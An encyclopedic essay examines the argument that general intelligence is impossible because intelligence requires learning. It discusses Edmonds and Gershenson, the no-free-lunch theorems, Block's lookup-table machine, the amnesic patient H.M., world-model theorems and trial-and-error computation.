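# Whether general intelligence is possible if intelligence requires learning

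## The argument that learning rules out general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence usually means a machine that would be intelligent in all areas, unlike a program that plays chess well but can do nothing else. Most of the dispute about it concerns whether and when engineers could build such a machine. A smaller literature asks whether anything, machine or animal, could be generally intelligent. Some contributors argue that nothing could, because intelligence requires learning and no way of learning is best in every environment.

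Bruce Edmonds and Carlos Gershenson made roughly this argument in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test* (2012), which they wrote as an invited talk for a conference marking Alan Turing's centenary. Edmonds worked at the Centre for Policy Modelling in Manchester and Gershenson at the National Autonomous University of Mexico. They concluded that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" because intelligence necessarily involves learning. The argument takes up a couple of paragraphs in an eleven-page paper that is mostly about conversation, culture and the limits of Turing's model of computation.

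The idea has persisted. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and his co-authors defended a related conclusion in 2026. The forum post *General intelligence test* makes much the same inference in one sentence: truly general intelligence is impossible because no algorithm can perform well in every environment.

### A newcomer in a town

An ordinary example is enough to introduce the argument's technical vocabulary. Suppose a woman moves to a small town where she knows nobody. On her first two Wednesdays there, she walks to the baker's after lunch and finds the door locked. From then on she buys her bread on Wednesday mornings.

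She is an agent, a system that receives observations and chooses actions. The town is her environment, which is whatever responds to her actions with observations (a locked door, a nod from a neighbour) and rewards (bread). Her history is the record of all her actions, observations and rewards so far. Her policy is the rule that gives her next action for every possible history, most of which she will never live through.

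Learning is a change in behaviour, caused by experience, that improves performance. The newcomer has learned something about the baker, but her policy has stayed the same. It already contained the instruction "after two locked doors on Wednesday afternoons, go in the morning", which applies now that she has found the door locked twice. So an agent with a fixed policy can learn, at least if one describes only its behaviour and not what goes on in its head.

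There is more than one possible explanation for the two times she found the bakery locked. The baker may close every Wednesday afternoon. He may close when it rains, if those two Wednesdays were the only wet days of the fortnight. Or he may have had two funerals to attend and will never close early again. Her history is consistent with all three, yet she settles on Wednesdays without much thought. A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that make it prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data.

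Such a bias can be written as a prior, a weighting of possible environments that the agent fixes before it sees any evidence. Suppose that the newcomer, while on the train, gave towns with a weekly half-day closing twice the weight of towns where shops shut for rain. Both kinds of town would produce what she saw on two wet Wednesdays, so the ratio is still two to one. She favors the Wednesday rule over the rain rule only because of her prior. She could distinguish the two rules by seeing whether the shops close on a dry Wednesday.

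Two further terms come from the theory of computation. A Turing machine, which Turing described in 1936, is a theoretical device that follows a finite table of instructions to read and write symbols, one at a time, on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other from a coded description of it, much as a laptop can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a reference machine, the universal computer or programming language chosen for measuring program lengths.

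A record of the baker's afternoons over ten years could use 1 for open and 0 for shut. If he shuts every Wednesday, a very short program can print the whole record by repeating one week. If he tosses a coin each day to decide whether to open, the shortest program will almost certainly be about as long as the record. The length of the shortest program is called the Kolmogorov complexity, and a newcomer whose prior favours towns where it is low expects regular hours. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses these ideas to define a measure of intelligence for arbitrary machines.

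### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument is as follows.

1. Intelligence requires learning.
2. No learning method is best across all environments.
3. A general intelligence would have to be a learning method that is best across all environments.

Therefore there is no general intelligence.

Let V(a, e) be the reward that agent a can expect in environment e. On one natural reading, the claim that no method is best means that for every learner a there is some environment e and some other learner b with V(b, e) greater than V(a, e). A general intelligence g, on the reading that the argument needs, would have V(g, e) at least as great as V(b, e) for every b and every e. The first claim implies that no learner can meet this condition. The premise that intelligence requires learning then rules out a general intelligence that never learns, which the claim about learners does not cover.

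Edmonds and Gershenson state that intelligence requires learning, but they most directly defend a narrower claim, that the sort of intelligence that could pass Turing's test needs both reasoning and learning. They move quickly from this claim to one about every sort of intelligence. Elsewhere in the paper, they call adaptivity a crucial aspect of intelligence and quote with approval a definition of intelligence as the ability to display adaptive behaviour.

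Edmonds and Gershenson also state that there is no universally best learning algorithm. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems, by which all learning methods perform equally when averaged uniformly over all possible problems. They take this to mean that anyone who wants a better learner has to use prior knowledge about the class of situations in which it will work, and that this class is only a part of all possible situations. In the town, the newcomer can learn from two locked doors because she expects regular hours. The same expectation would serve her badly where the baker opens and shuts on a whim. They add that a learner still has assumptions of its own even if it reasons about its own reasoning, learns how to learn, or carries a long list of special cases.

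*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) gives a recent and more formal version of this step. It argues that any claim that a system learns in general assumes a distribution of tasks, even if nobody has stated it. Fixing that distribution makes the learning problem well defined, but the problem is then no longer universal.

The numbered version keeps an ambiguity in "best", which can mean best in each environment or best on average over all of them. Edmonds and Gershenson use both senses. They discuss averages when they cite the theorems, but they conclude something about individual failures, that every algorithm will have "blind spots" where another, possibly simpler algorithm does better. The forum post makes a stronger claim than either, since an agent that isn't the best in an environment might still perform well there.

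Edmonds and Gershenson's argument needs the premise that a general intelligence would have to be a universally best learner, but they never state it. They come closest in their remark about blind spots and in their claim that intelligence has no ideal form and is relative to an entity's goals and surroundings, so that creatures cannot be ranked on a single scale with humans at the top. They point out that rats can beat people at finding their way through mazes and that social insects are rather good at collective decisions. If such examples are meant to count against general intelligence, then "general" must mean something like "unbeaten at any task".

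Other writers use "general intelligence" to mean something less demanding. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) uses it to mean the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain of tasks, given sufficient time and information. An agent could have that capacity and still lose to a specialist in every domain. Anyone who completes Edmonds and Gershenson's argument for them therefore has to choose a definition first.

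### The long Turing test

The argument seems less abrupt in its original context. In the Turing test, which Turing proposed in 1950, a judge holds a typed conversation with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Turing guessed that by 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling the two apart after five minutes, as Robert Epstein recalls in his introduction to Epstein, Roberts and Beber's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2009).

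Five minutes is not long, and a machine can get surprisingly far in one sitting without learning anything. Mark Humphrys's chapter in the same book describes MGonz, a chat program he left running on a university network in Dublin in the late 1980s. MGonz had no memory of what its partner had typed earlier. It mostly insulted people and asked about their sex lives, and by Humphrys's account one stranger was so busy defending himself that he never noticed he was arguing with a program.

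Edmonds and Gershenson have in mind a different test that extends over a long period. The judge can go away, check what the partner claimed, and come back to the same topics with harder questions. The partner has to pick up the judge's style, understand the judge's point of view, and remember which matters the judge cares about. They compare a machine that cannot do this to a patient who keeps all his old memories but can no longer form new ones. Such a patient seems normal at first, but the deficit becomes obvious over time.

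The comparison also answers an obvious rejoinder. Someone could let a machine learn for years, freeze the result, and install it as a fixed program. Edmonds and Gershenson accept that this is possible, and that the frozen program might do well in a short test. Their reply is that the conversation itself becomes part of what the partner has to learn, so the frozen program would fall behind in later sessions. Nor would anyone have designed it in a meaningful sense, since most of its content came from experience. Hence the paper's subtitle, in which they deny that an "out-of-the-box" Turing machine will pass. (They also offer a proof, built on the halting problem, that learning and computation are different things; the conclusion about general intelligence does not depend on it.)

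In their view, a machine would have to learn a culture. They rely on the social intelligence hypothesis, a theory of why large brains gave humans an evolutionary advantage. According to the theory, brains let people coordinate and build up shared knowledge, and groups with shared knowledge can settle in places as different as the tundra and the Kalahari. Skill at chess or puzzles is a by-product, because the selective advantage comes from belonging to a society that invents and discusses puzzles, not from being able to solve them.

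If the hypothesis is right, a machine would need a long period of learning within a human society before it could pass for a member. Human intelligence, the usual example of general intelligence, would also be a specialised adaptation to living in groups that accumulate knowledge, norms and stories. Edmonds and Gershenson call it "sheer hubris" to believe the contrary, that humankind will eventually be able to work anything out.

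So Edmonds and Gershenson are content with a test that covers only the human kind of intelligence. The cognitive scientist Robert French had criticized Turing's test for this limitation, but they think there is no general kind of intelligence that it could have measured instead.

### Where the idea came from

Turing thought that an intelligent machine would need schooling. Proudfoot (2017) recounts Turing's proposal to start with what he called a child machine, which would have very little ability to carry out elaborate operations, and to educate it. The proposal is about how to build an intelligent machine and gives no reason to think that a general one is impossible.

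Much the same is true of Edmonds's earliest paper on the subject, *The constructability of artificial intelligence* (Edmonds 2000; preprint 1999), which treats Turing's test as a test of whether an entity can play a social role. Edmonds argues that anyone is unlikely to be able to design such an entity completely in advance, and that it would need a considerable period of training in place. He also argues that a machine can exist in the mathematical sense even if there is no planned way to construct it. This is his reply to the argument that a Turing machine able to pass the test must exist, since people pass it and their thinking might be the work of such a machine, and that engineers could therefore build one.

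Random selection might produce an intelligent machine where deliberate design fails. In passages that Sloss (2001) quotes and discusses in *Re: Edmonds*, Edmonds imagines a program that picks a Turing machine at random, with longer machines less likely to be picked. The program could pick any Turing machine, but nobody would know beforehand whether the machine would do what they wanted. Somebody would have to check it afterwards, and the Turing test is well suited to that. Edmonds then wonders whether a machine that owed so much to chance and training should still be called artificial. If scientists assembled a human embryo molecule by molecule and the child grew up normally, the adult would pass the test, but it would be strange to call that adult artificial.

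*The social embedding of intelligence* (Edmonds, 2008), a chapter in the same collection in which Humphrys described MGonz, makes the impossibility claim in a section titled "The Impossibility of a Universal Intelligence". The section gives a fuller version of the argument than Edmonds's paper with Gershenson.

Edmonds begins with the universal Turing machine and the General Problem Solver, two ideas that he thinks encouraged people to believe in a universal intelligence. The General Problem Solver was an early AI program that broke a goal into smaller goals until it could reach each of them. Both ideas are universal only in a limited sense. The Turing machine is useful to someone who already has the right program, and the problem solver works only on information that is consistent and complete enough. In ordinary life, people have too little information or too much. When they have too little,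 they may try an experiment, and when two of their beliefs conflict, they have to decide which to give up. Learning makes this possible, so Edmonds concludes that it is part of any intelligence able to operate on its own.

He then draws a trade-off from the no-free-lunch theorems. A method that learns more effectively than random search does so by exploiting knowledge of its domain, and it is efficient only where that knowledge holds. The wider the domain, the less efficient the method might be. He concedes that the theorems are highly abstract, because they cover strange functions that hardly anyone cares about.

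He also considers a proposal to get around the trade-off by combining many learning methods with a controller that picks the right one for each situation. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had suggested that emotions do something like this in people. Edmonds answers that choosing takes resources, and that in general no controller can choose correctly. The proposal replaces the search for a solution with a search for a method of finding solutions, which is usually no easier.

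His conclusion, that intelligence is "only effective and efficient when adapted to the circumstances it is used in", is milder than the section's title. Human intelligence seems to him more widely applicable than that of other animals, at least in the short run, but he calls this a marginal generality that involves a trade-off. He is less guarded on the chapter's opening page, where he says that there is no such thing as a general intelligence, a claim he and Gershenson repeat four years later.

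Edmonds, too, gives the example of a newcomer, an immigrant who has to learn many skills specific to the new culture. Reading about the country beforehand is no substitute for years of living in it. But he adds that the immigrant learns faster than a child does, because she has already learned one human culture and much of what she knows carries over. This carryover matters for what "general" might mean.

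### Four ways to be impossible

The claim that a notion of intelligence is impossible can mean any of four things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

The notion of general intelligence may be contradictory by definition. An example of such a contradiction is an agent that earns more reward than every agent, including itself. We can reject that notion without knowing anything about environments.

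The notion may instead be coherent but unsatisfiable, because no agent could satisfy it in the environments under consideration. For example, suppose two towns look identical from the station. In the first, a stranger earns a reward of 1 for turning left and nothing for turning right. In the second, the rewards are reversed. We can coherently describe an agent that is certain to earn the full reward on its first move in both towns, but no such agent can exist, however powerful, because nothing it observes before that move distinguishes the towns. If it turns left with probability p, its expected reward is p in the first town and 1 − p in the second. An agent could meet the requirement if only one of the towns were under consideration, whereas no agent could meet a contradictory requirement in any environment.

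A notion can also be satisfiable, but not by any computer. One example is an agent that correctly answers, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Each of these questions has a right answer, so the complete set of right answers exists as a mathematical object, but Turing proved that no Turing machine can produce them all. *Will AI Succeed?* uses this result about the halting problem as its model of a generally accepted proof of non-computability, and contrasts it with the arguments that human thinking is not computable, which have not been generally accepted.

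Finally, a computer might satisfy the notion in principle but need more resources than anyone could provide. Suppose the newcomer has two possible actions a day, and the town answers each with one of ten combinations of observation and reward. After thirty days there are 20 to the power of 30 possible histories, or about 10 to the power of 39. An agent that looks up a good next action for each history in a finished table is computable, because the table is finite, but no one could store a table that large.

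Published arguments against general intelligence support different conclusions. The forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* limits its claim to computable intelligences. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) argues that two other critics of AI, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, claim to show that artificial general intelligence cannot succeed but show only that it is impractical with current mathematical techniques. Edmonds's 2008 point about choosing among learning methods is partly about the effort required, which the theorems he cites do not address. Edmonds and Gershenson's "no such thing" could mean that general intelligence is contradictory or merely that it is unsatisfiable, and they do not say which.

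## Whether intelligence requires learning

Suppose the stranger now stays for 100 rounds in one of the two towns that look identical from the station. One town pays 1 for each left turn and the other pays 1 for each right turn. Apart from the payments, she sees the same things in both.

Suppose she ignores the payments. She may still vary her turns by following a timetable or tossing coins. But nothing she reacts to differs between the towns, so her chance p of turning left in a given round is the same in both. Her expected rewards for that round are again p in one town and 1 − p in the other, which add up to 1. Over 100 rounds, her expected totals for the two towns add up to 100, so they average 50 and at least one of them is no more than 50.

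Now suppose she starts with a left turn, repeats any turn that was rewarded, and switches after one that wasn't. She earns 100 in the town that rewards left turns. In the town that rewards right turns, she misses the first reward and earns 99. No policy has a higher average across the two towns, because the expected rewards for the first round add up to 1 and each of the other 99 rounds can add at most 2, for a maximum total of 199.

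So an agent that expects more than 50 in both towns must let its actions depend on its history. This would not hold if some single action paid in both towns, or if every corner had a sign naming the town, since the agent could then earn 100 in both by following the signs, without any learning. Depending on history also doesn't guarantee success. A stranger who switches after every success and repeats every failure, again starting with a left turn, earns 1 in the left-paying town and nothing in the other.

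Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, proved a more general version. Their agent may be in any of several environments, which they call domains, and nobody tells it which. It chooses actions from its current goal and a memory computed from its history. Consider two domains in which every near-optimal policy reaches the same state with probability at least ρ, and in which the good actions at that state have no overlap. Let g be the least that a bad action there would cost, and let ε be the most by which the agent falls short of the best possible value in either domain. Then the contents of its memory on reaching that state must differ between the domains by at least

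1 − ε/(ργ^t g) − ε/(ργ^u g).

Here t and u are the times at which the agent reaches the state in the two domains, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. The difference is a total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If ρ and g are both 1, ε is 0.1 and delay hardly matters, the distance is at least 0.8.

They also ran an experiment in a small grid world where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent can see whether its goal is at the end of the upper or the lower arm, but the up and down controls are swapped in one of the two domains. An agent that just picks an arm succeeds half the time. A neural network without memory succeeded only 19 percent of the time, because it often remained at the fork until time ran out. A network that could see its last three steps reached 88 percent, and recurrent networks, which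 carry information forward through the whole episode, reached 75 to 78 percent. The recurrent networks probably failed more because they were hard to train than because the domain was hidden, since a recurrent network that was told the domain also reached only 78 percent.

Yamin and colleagues then tried to identify the domain from the networks' internal states. When an agent first reached the fork, the researchers did no better than chance, because nothing in the corridor distinguishes the domains. After an agent with memory had tried an arm and come back, they identified the domain 97 to 100 percent of the time.

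### A table that never changes

The stranger who switches after a failure follows the same policy throughout, as does the newcomer at the baker's. Only one bit of her memory changes, the one that records which turn to make next. Whether she has learned anything depends on whether learning means a change in behaviour or a change in the rules that produce it. The same question arises for language models, whose weights usually stay fixed during a conversation.

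In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations by looking up its replies in a list. Its programmers set a time limit, say an hour. Only finitely many typed conversations fit into an hour, and the programmers list all those in which the machine's half is sensible. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line, until the hour is up.

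The machine would have a sensible answer to anything the judge might type, but it would only look its answers up. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers was the programmers'. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. On this view, two systems could behave the same way in every situation, actual or hypothetical, and still differ in intelligence.

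A similar table would work in the two towns. Its first entries would be "no history: left", "left, paid: left" and "left, unpaid: right". A table with an entry for every sequence of turns and payments up to the hundredth round would need about 5 × 10^59 entries, and it would produce exactly the same turns as the stranger's one-sentence rule. By the behavioural standard, if she learns which town she is in, so does the table, but if learning requires a change of rules, neither of them learns.

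Block's machine never changes and seems stupid, but this does not show that intelligence requires learning, because Block objected to the way the machine finds its answers. His objection would not apply to a machine that kept a transcript of the conversation and reasoned out each reply from fixed principles, even though that machine's program would never change either. Anyone who thinks Block's machine is intelligent must accept that intelligence is possible without a change of rules.

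Block's machine also weakens Edmonds and Gershenson's claim that a frozen program would fall behind in later sessions of a long Turing test. A program that kept no record of the conversation would fall behind, but Block's programmers could write entries for later sessions, up to whatever limit they chose, that took account of everything the judge had said earlier. Passing the test requires a program to use the conversation's history, but not to rewrite its own rules.

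The obvious objection to Block is that nobody could build the table. He answered that his point was about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible. One might accept that answer about the concept and still care more about machines that could exist.

Any device small enough to build would have to replace most of the entries with general rules like the stranger's, so Block's objection that it merely retrieves entries would no longer apply.

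Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agreed that the machine lacks intelligence but argued that the fault is in its linguistic behaviour. He compared the machine to a suitor who recites love poetry that a friend is whispering to him. The suitor's lines are good, but he is not the one conversing. If Ben-Yami is right, the example gives no reason to look inside an agent before calling it intelligent.

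James Moor's reading of the Turing test avoids the problem differently. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* recounts that Moor treated a pass as good evidence of intelligence, but a judge could revise that conclusion in light of later evidence. A judge who opened the machine and found a lookup table could then withdraw the verdict. This protects the test, but it concedes to Block that the inside of the machine matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, philosophers often cite Block's example as a knockdown objection to the claim that a pass is logically sufficient for intelligence, but Moor does not make that claim.

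### Containing a model and learning one

A theorem appears to support the premise more directly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) claim in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goals "must have learned a predictive model of its environment".

They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent's goal is either a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences, and it acts without randomness. It counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

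Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some particular next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy determines an estimate of P whose error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for an agent that can handle 101 subgoals, and about 0.0075 for one that can handle 10,001.

Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.3, and an experimenter wants to extract an agent's estimate of that probability. The experimenter gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a blue button, after which the door must open at most k times in 100 pulls, or a red button, after which the door must open more than k times. A competent agent presses red when k is 10 and blue when k is 50. The experimenter raises k step by step, finds that the agent switches buttons at around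 30, and infers that the probability is about 0.3 without ever pulling the lever.

Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents mastered longer goals. The result does not cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because such an agent can be optimal with a policy that contains no information about the probabilities.

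*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) had earlier proved a similar result for agents that face changes in their environment. Its example is a doctor who must make good decisions, without first experimenting, on a new ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. For almost all tasks of the kind the paper considers, if an agent decides well across a large enough range of such changes, its policy encodes an approximate causal model of what influences what and how strongly. The proof assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred and that its decision does not alter the environment it is deciding about. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that they see only in part. It also shows that competence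 at a smaller set of goals is enough.

These theorems hold wherever the policy came from, so they apply to agents of any design but cannot show that an agent learned its model. If Block's programmers knew how often the lever opened the door, they could write a table with an entry for every goal and every history. The table would meet the definition of competence, and an experimenter could extract the probability of 0.3 from it, although it had never had any experience. Richens and colleagues caution that they prove only that the policy encodes a model. They do not claim that the agent uses the model, or make any deeper claim about what it knows.

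Their agent also faces only one environment, so it can arrive with a policy made for that environment. The stranger could not do this, because no one knew which town she would be in. Yamin and colleagues combine the two situations in a second theorem. If an agent's memory holds enough information to predict how well the agent could do at certain test goals, then the memory also determines an approximate model of what each action would do next in the current domain. Nobody tells the agent which domain it is in, so anything it knows about this must come from its history. The agent has therefore learned this part of the model, at least in the behavioural sense. A designer could still have supplied the rest, including the list of domains the agent might encounter.

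### Amnesia, instinct and childhood

Edmonds and Gershenson's comparison is with patients who cannot form new memories, the best known of whom is Henry Molaison, called H.M. in the medical literature. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both his temporal lobes to relieve severe epilepsy. Afterwards H.M. could not form lasting memories of events. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described him in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957). When they tested him in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953. He scored 67 on a standard memory scale on which 100 is average, but his IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation.

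If intelligence required the ability to form lasting memories of events, H.M. should have had very little intelligence. One objection is that an IQ test is the wrong measure. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter call the usual IQ tests static because they measure knowledge and one-off problem solving but don't directly measure the ability to learn. In a dynamic test, the examiner comments on each attempt before setting the next problem. H.M. would presumably have done badly on a dynamic test spread over several days. Still, it would be strange to say that he used no intelligence to solve the problems in the ordinary test.

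Henry Molaison remained intelligent after an operation left him largely unable to form lasting memories of events, but he could still learn in other ways. He could keep a question in mind while he answered it, so his behaviour depended on his recent history. Brenda Milner found that over three days he got better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, even though he did not remember practising. He had also spent 27 years learning before the operation. His case is evidence against the claim that intelligence requires new lasting memories of events, but it does not show that someone could be intelligent without ever having learned anything.

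In a footnote, Edmonds and Gershenson allow that such a patient might pass their long Turing test if the judge expected some candidates to have the condition. So the test can detect a difference from healthy adults that is not necessarily a lack of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions includes a broader one by S. S. Colvin, under which a person is intelligent "insofar as he has learned, or can learn, to adjust himself to his environment". This covers H.M., who had already learned to do so, as well as newborn babies, who can learn to.

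Innate skills are harder to reconcile with the view that intelligence requires learning. A spider can spin a good web at its first attempt. One could deny that this takes intelligence, or say that evolution did the learning. Edmonds and Gershenson suggest something like the second answer for plants and bacteria. They think it might often be more accurate to attribute the intelligence to evolution, which they call the underlying learning process, than to the organism.

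That would save the premise, but the intelligence would no longer belong to the spider. It would also be unclear how much of a person's intelligence belongs to the person, since people inherit a good deal too. And a lineage of spiders changes its behaviour over many generations without any one spider having to change. Even evolution isn't strictly necessary. Edmonds's program that picks Turing machines at random might, by a very unlikely chance, pick one that behaves exactly like a well-educated adult. If intelligence depends only on behaviour, that machine would be intelligent from the start, with no learning in its past.

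Children learn quickly but cannot yet do much. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and answer that it depends on the time scale. Someone who can deal with a hard problem at once is showing experience more than intelligence. Given unlimited time, though, even a dull agent might succeed by trial and error. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows.

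Which of two agents an examiner prefers can depend on how long the test lasts. For example, one agent might soon find a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds, the first agent has about 90 and the explorer about 36. The explorer catches up at round 640 and leads by 936 to 900 at round 1,000.

### Adaptation or performance

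Pei Wang, a computer scientist who has spent decades on a general-purpose reasoning system, makes the strongest case that intelligence requires learning. He defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. He calls them insufficient because the system has limited computing power, must respond in real time, and may at any moment face a task that nobody prepared it for.

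Every person and animal has to act with limited knowledge and time. A system that already had the answer to every question, or unlimited time to work it out, would not need the abilities that people usually regard as signs of intelligence, such as guessing well from little evidence or deciding what to think about first. Wang's definition excludes Block's table, however good its conversation, because its programmers have given it all the knowledge it will ever need. François Chollet similarly defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

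The drawback of Wang's definition is that it makes the premise that intelligence requires learning true by definition. Someone who thinks H.M.'s test answers showed intelligence, regardless of what he could learn afterwards, will think Wang's definition describes one important kind of intelligence. Under the definition, a system that started with very little knowledge could also count as intelligent because it constantly adapts, even if it does poorly at everything.

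Legg and Hutter take the rival view that intelligence is a matter of performance. They define it informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Reasoning, planning and learning may produce this ability, but the definition does not require any of them. Their formal definition treats the agent as a policy and leaves open how it arrives at its actions, so Block's table would get the same score as a person with the same policy.

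Even so, an agent has to learn if it is to do well across a range of environments. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. If the player knows the coins are fair, it should always guess "one", which is right half the time, and learning can't improve on that. If the player might be given any pair of coins, including biased ones, it has to watch the results and adjust its guesses to play well.

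Edmonds and Gershenson can therefore give up the claim that all intelligence requires learning, which depends on how intelligence is defined, and keep the narrower claim that general intelligence does. To do well in a wide enough range of environments, an agent must cope with pairs like the two towns, where it has to act on what has happened to it. This is learning only in the behavioural sense, and a program whose rules never change can do it.

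## Whether learning is something other than computation

Edmonds and Gershenson think that learning, unlike computation, has no universal form. They therefore reject the analogy between a universal Turing machine, which can imitate every other machine, and a mind that could in principle do the work of every other mind.

Mathematicians have defined "computable" in many ways, and the definitions all cover the same functions. This agreement is the main support for the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can compute whatever any step-by-step method can. Nobody has found a similar agreement about learning, and the many kinds of learning process rely on different assumptions.

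They are right that a universal computer gives no reason to expect a universal intelligence, but Edmonds pointed out a simpler reason in 2008, which is that a universal machine is useful only to someone who already has the right program. It can run any learning program, good or bad, but it isn't the best machine at anything, and it usually takes more steps than the machine it imitates. Even if brains are roughly Turing machines, as some people maintain, that would only mean a computer could run whatever a brain runs.

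Edmonds and Gershenson also make the stronger claim that learning is fundamentally different from computation, and offer a proof. If they are right, a Turing machine is the wrong model for anything that learns, and theorems about programs might be of little use in determining how general an intelligence could be.

### The limited halting problem

The proof concerns one kind of learner, which Edmonds and Gershenson call an adequate incremental learner. They define it by four conditions.

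1. It consists of a computational process and a model, which is a set of data.
2. Somebody can judge how true or adequate the model is about something outside it, the target.
3. The process repeatedly receives information from the target and uses it to change the model, which never becomes less adequate.
4. After finitely many rounds, the model is as adequate as it can be.

Edmonds and Gershenson say that this does not cover all learning, since some learners occasionally make their models worse. It excludes even some very ordinary learners, such as someone who estimates how often a fair coin lands heads by taking the share of heads so far. After one head and one tail the estimate is exactly right, and the third toss always makes it wrong. But their argument requires only one kind of learning that can do something computation cannot.

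The example starts from a numbered list of all programs. Each program takes a whole number as input and either halts or runs forever. For a given n, the limited halting problem is to fill in a table with a row for each of the first n programs and a column for each input from 0 to n − 1. The correct entry is 1 if the program halts on that input and 0 if it doesn't.

For any single n, some program prints the correct table, because the table is finite. If n is 2, there are only 16 ways to fill the four cells, so one of 16 very short programs prints the correct table, but it is difficult to find out which one.

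The learner begins with a table full of zeros. On its first pass it runs every program on every input for one step, on its second pass for two steps, and so on without end. Whenever a program halts, the learner writes a 1 in the corresponding cell. (The published listing omits the instruction that raises the number of steps. Taken literally, it would repeat the first pass for ever, but the intention is clear.)

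This procedure meets the definition. The learner changes a cell only from 0 to 1, and only after the program has halted, so the table never gets worse. Every program that halts does so after a finite number of steps, and there are only n² cells, so the table is correct after some finite number of passes.

If some other program could take any n, produce the correct table and halt, anyone could use it to find out whether a given program halts on a given input. To learn whether program 7 halts on input 12, for example, they would generate the table with 13 rows and 13 columns and read the cell in row 7 under input 12. The same method would work for every program and input, so it would solve the general halting problem, which is impossible. Therefore, no program can halt with the correct table for every n.

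Edmonds and Gershenson conclude that the learner's resulting model is "not computable by a TM" (Turing machine). That wording is too strong, because each finished table is finite and therefore computable. The function that maps each n to its correct table is uncomputable.

A small example shows why no one can simply wait for the learner to finish. Let n be 2, and suppose the four runs go as follows.

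| | Input 0 | Input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | halts after 3 steps | never halts |
| Program 2 | halts after 1,000 steps | never halts |

On the third pass, the learner writes a 1 for program 1 on input 0. The table then stays unchanged, and wrong, for the next 996 passes. On pass 1,000, the learner writes a 1 for program 2 on input 0, and the table is correct from then on. But someone who looks at it on pass 1,996 has seen 996 passes without a change, just as they had on pass 999, when the table was still wrong.

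In an easy case, a person might read program 2 and prove that it loops forever on input 1. No mechanical method can do this for every program that loops, because combining such a method with the learner would solve the halting problem.

### Right in the end but never sure

Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold had described this kind of procedure in 1965, in consecutive papers in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Edmonds and Gershenson cite neither. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam asked which questions a machine could decide if it could "change its mind" any finite number of times and did not have to show when it had finished. In *Limiting recursion*, Gold considered procedures that produce an endless sequence of guesses. Such a procedure solves a problem in the limit if, from some point on, every guess is the same correct answer.

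In Putnam's version, a property of numbers is a trial and error predicate if there is a computable function f(x, y) that, for every x, settles as y increases, at 1 if x has the property and at 0 if it does not. In the halting table, x would stand for a program together with its input, y for the number of passes, and f(x, y) for the entry after that many passes. An ordinary program can work out the entry after any given number of passes and then halt, but no program can work out, for every x, the value at which the entries settle.

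Putnam also classified predicates by how often the machine might have to change its answer. For halting, it needs at most one change, because the learner can turn a 0 into a 1 but never has to turn it back. A table with n² cells therefore changes at most n² times, or four times in the small example. But we can't tell from this limit when the last change has happened.

However, knowing the exact number of changes would be enough for the learner to know when to stop. If it were told that exactly two of the four cells should contain a 1, it could stop on pass 1,000 with a table that was certainly correct. For a table with 100 rows and 100 columns, the number is at most 10,000, so a hint of 14 binary digits would be enough. But no program can compute the right hint for every n, since that would again solve the halting problem.

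In a 1961 report with nearly the same title, Putnam compared trial and error to "Humean induction", after the philosopher David Hume, who argued that past regularities cannot prove what will happen next. Someone who always assumes the latest answer is correct makes only finitely many mistakes, but can never be sure she has made the last one. The newcomer who expects the baker to close on Wednesdays is in much the same position.

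Kelly (2003), in *Uncomputability*, recommends treating uncomputable problems as many philosophers treat empirical inquiry, as a process that may converge to the truth without halting or signalling that it has converged. His resulting notion of "hyper-computability" keeps the classical machines and changes only the standard of success. The logician Terwijn likewise notes that the idea of learning as a limit process is central to many formal models of learning, especially Gold's.

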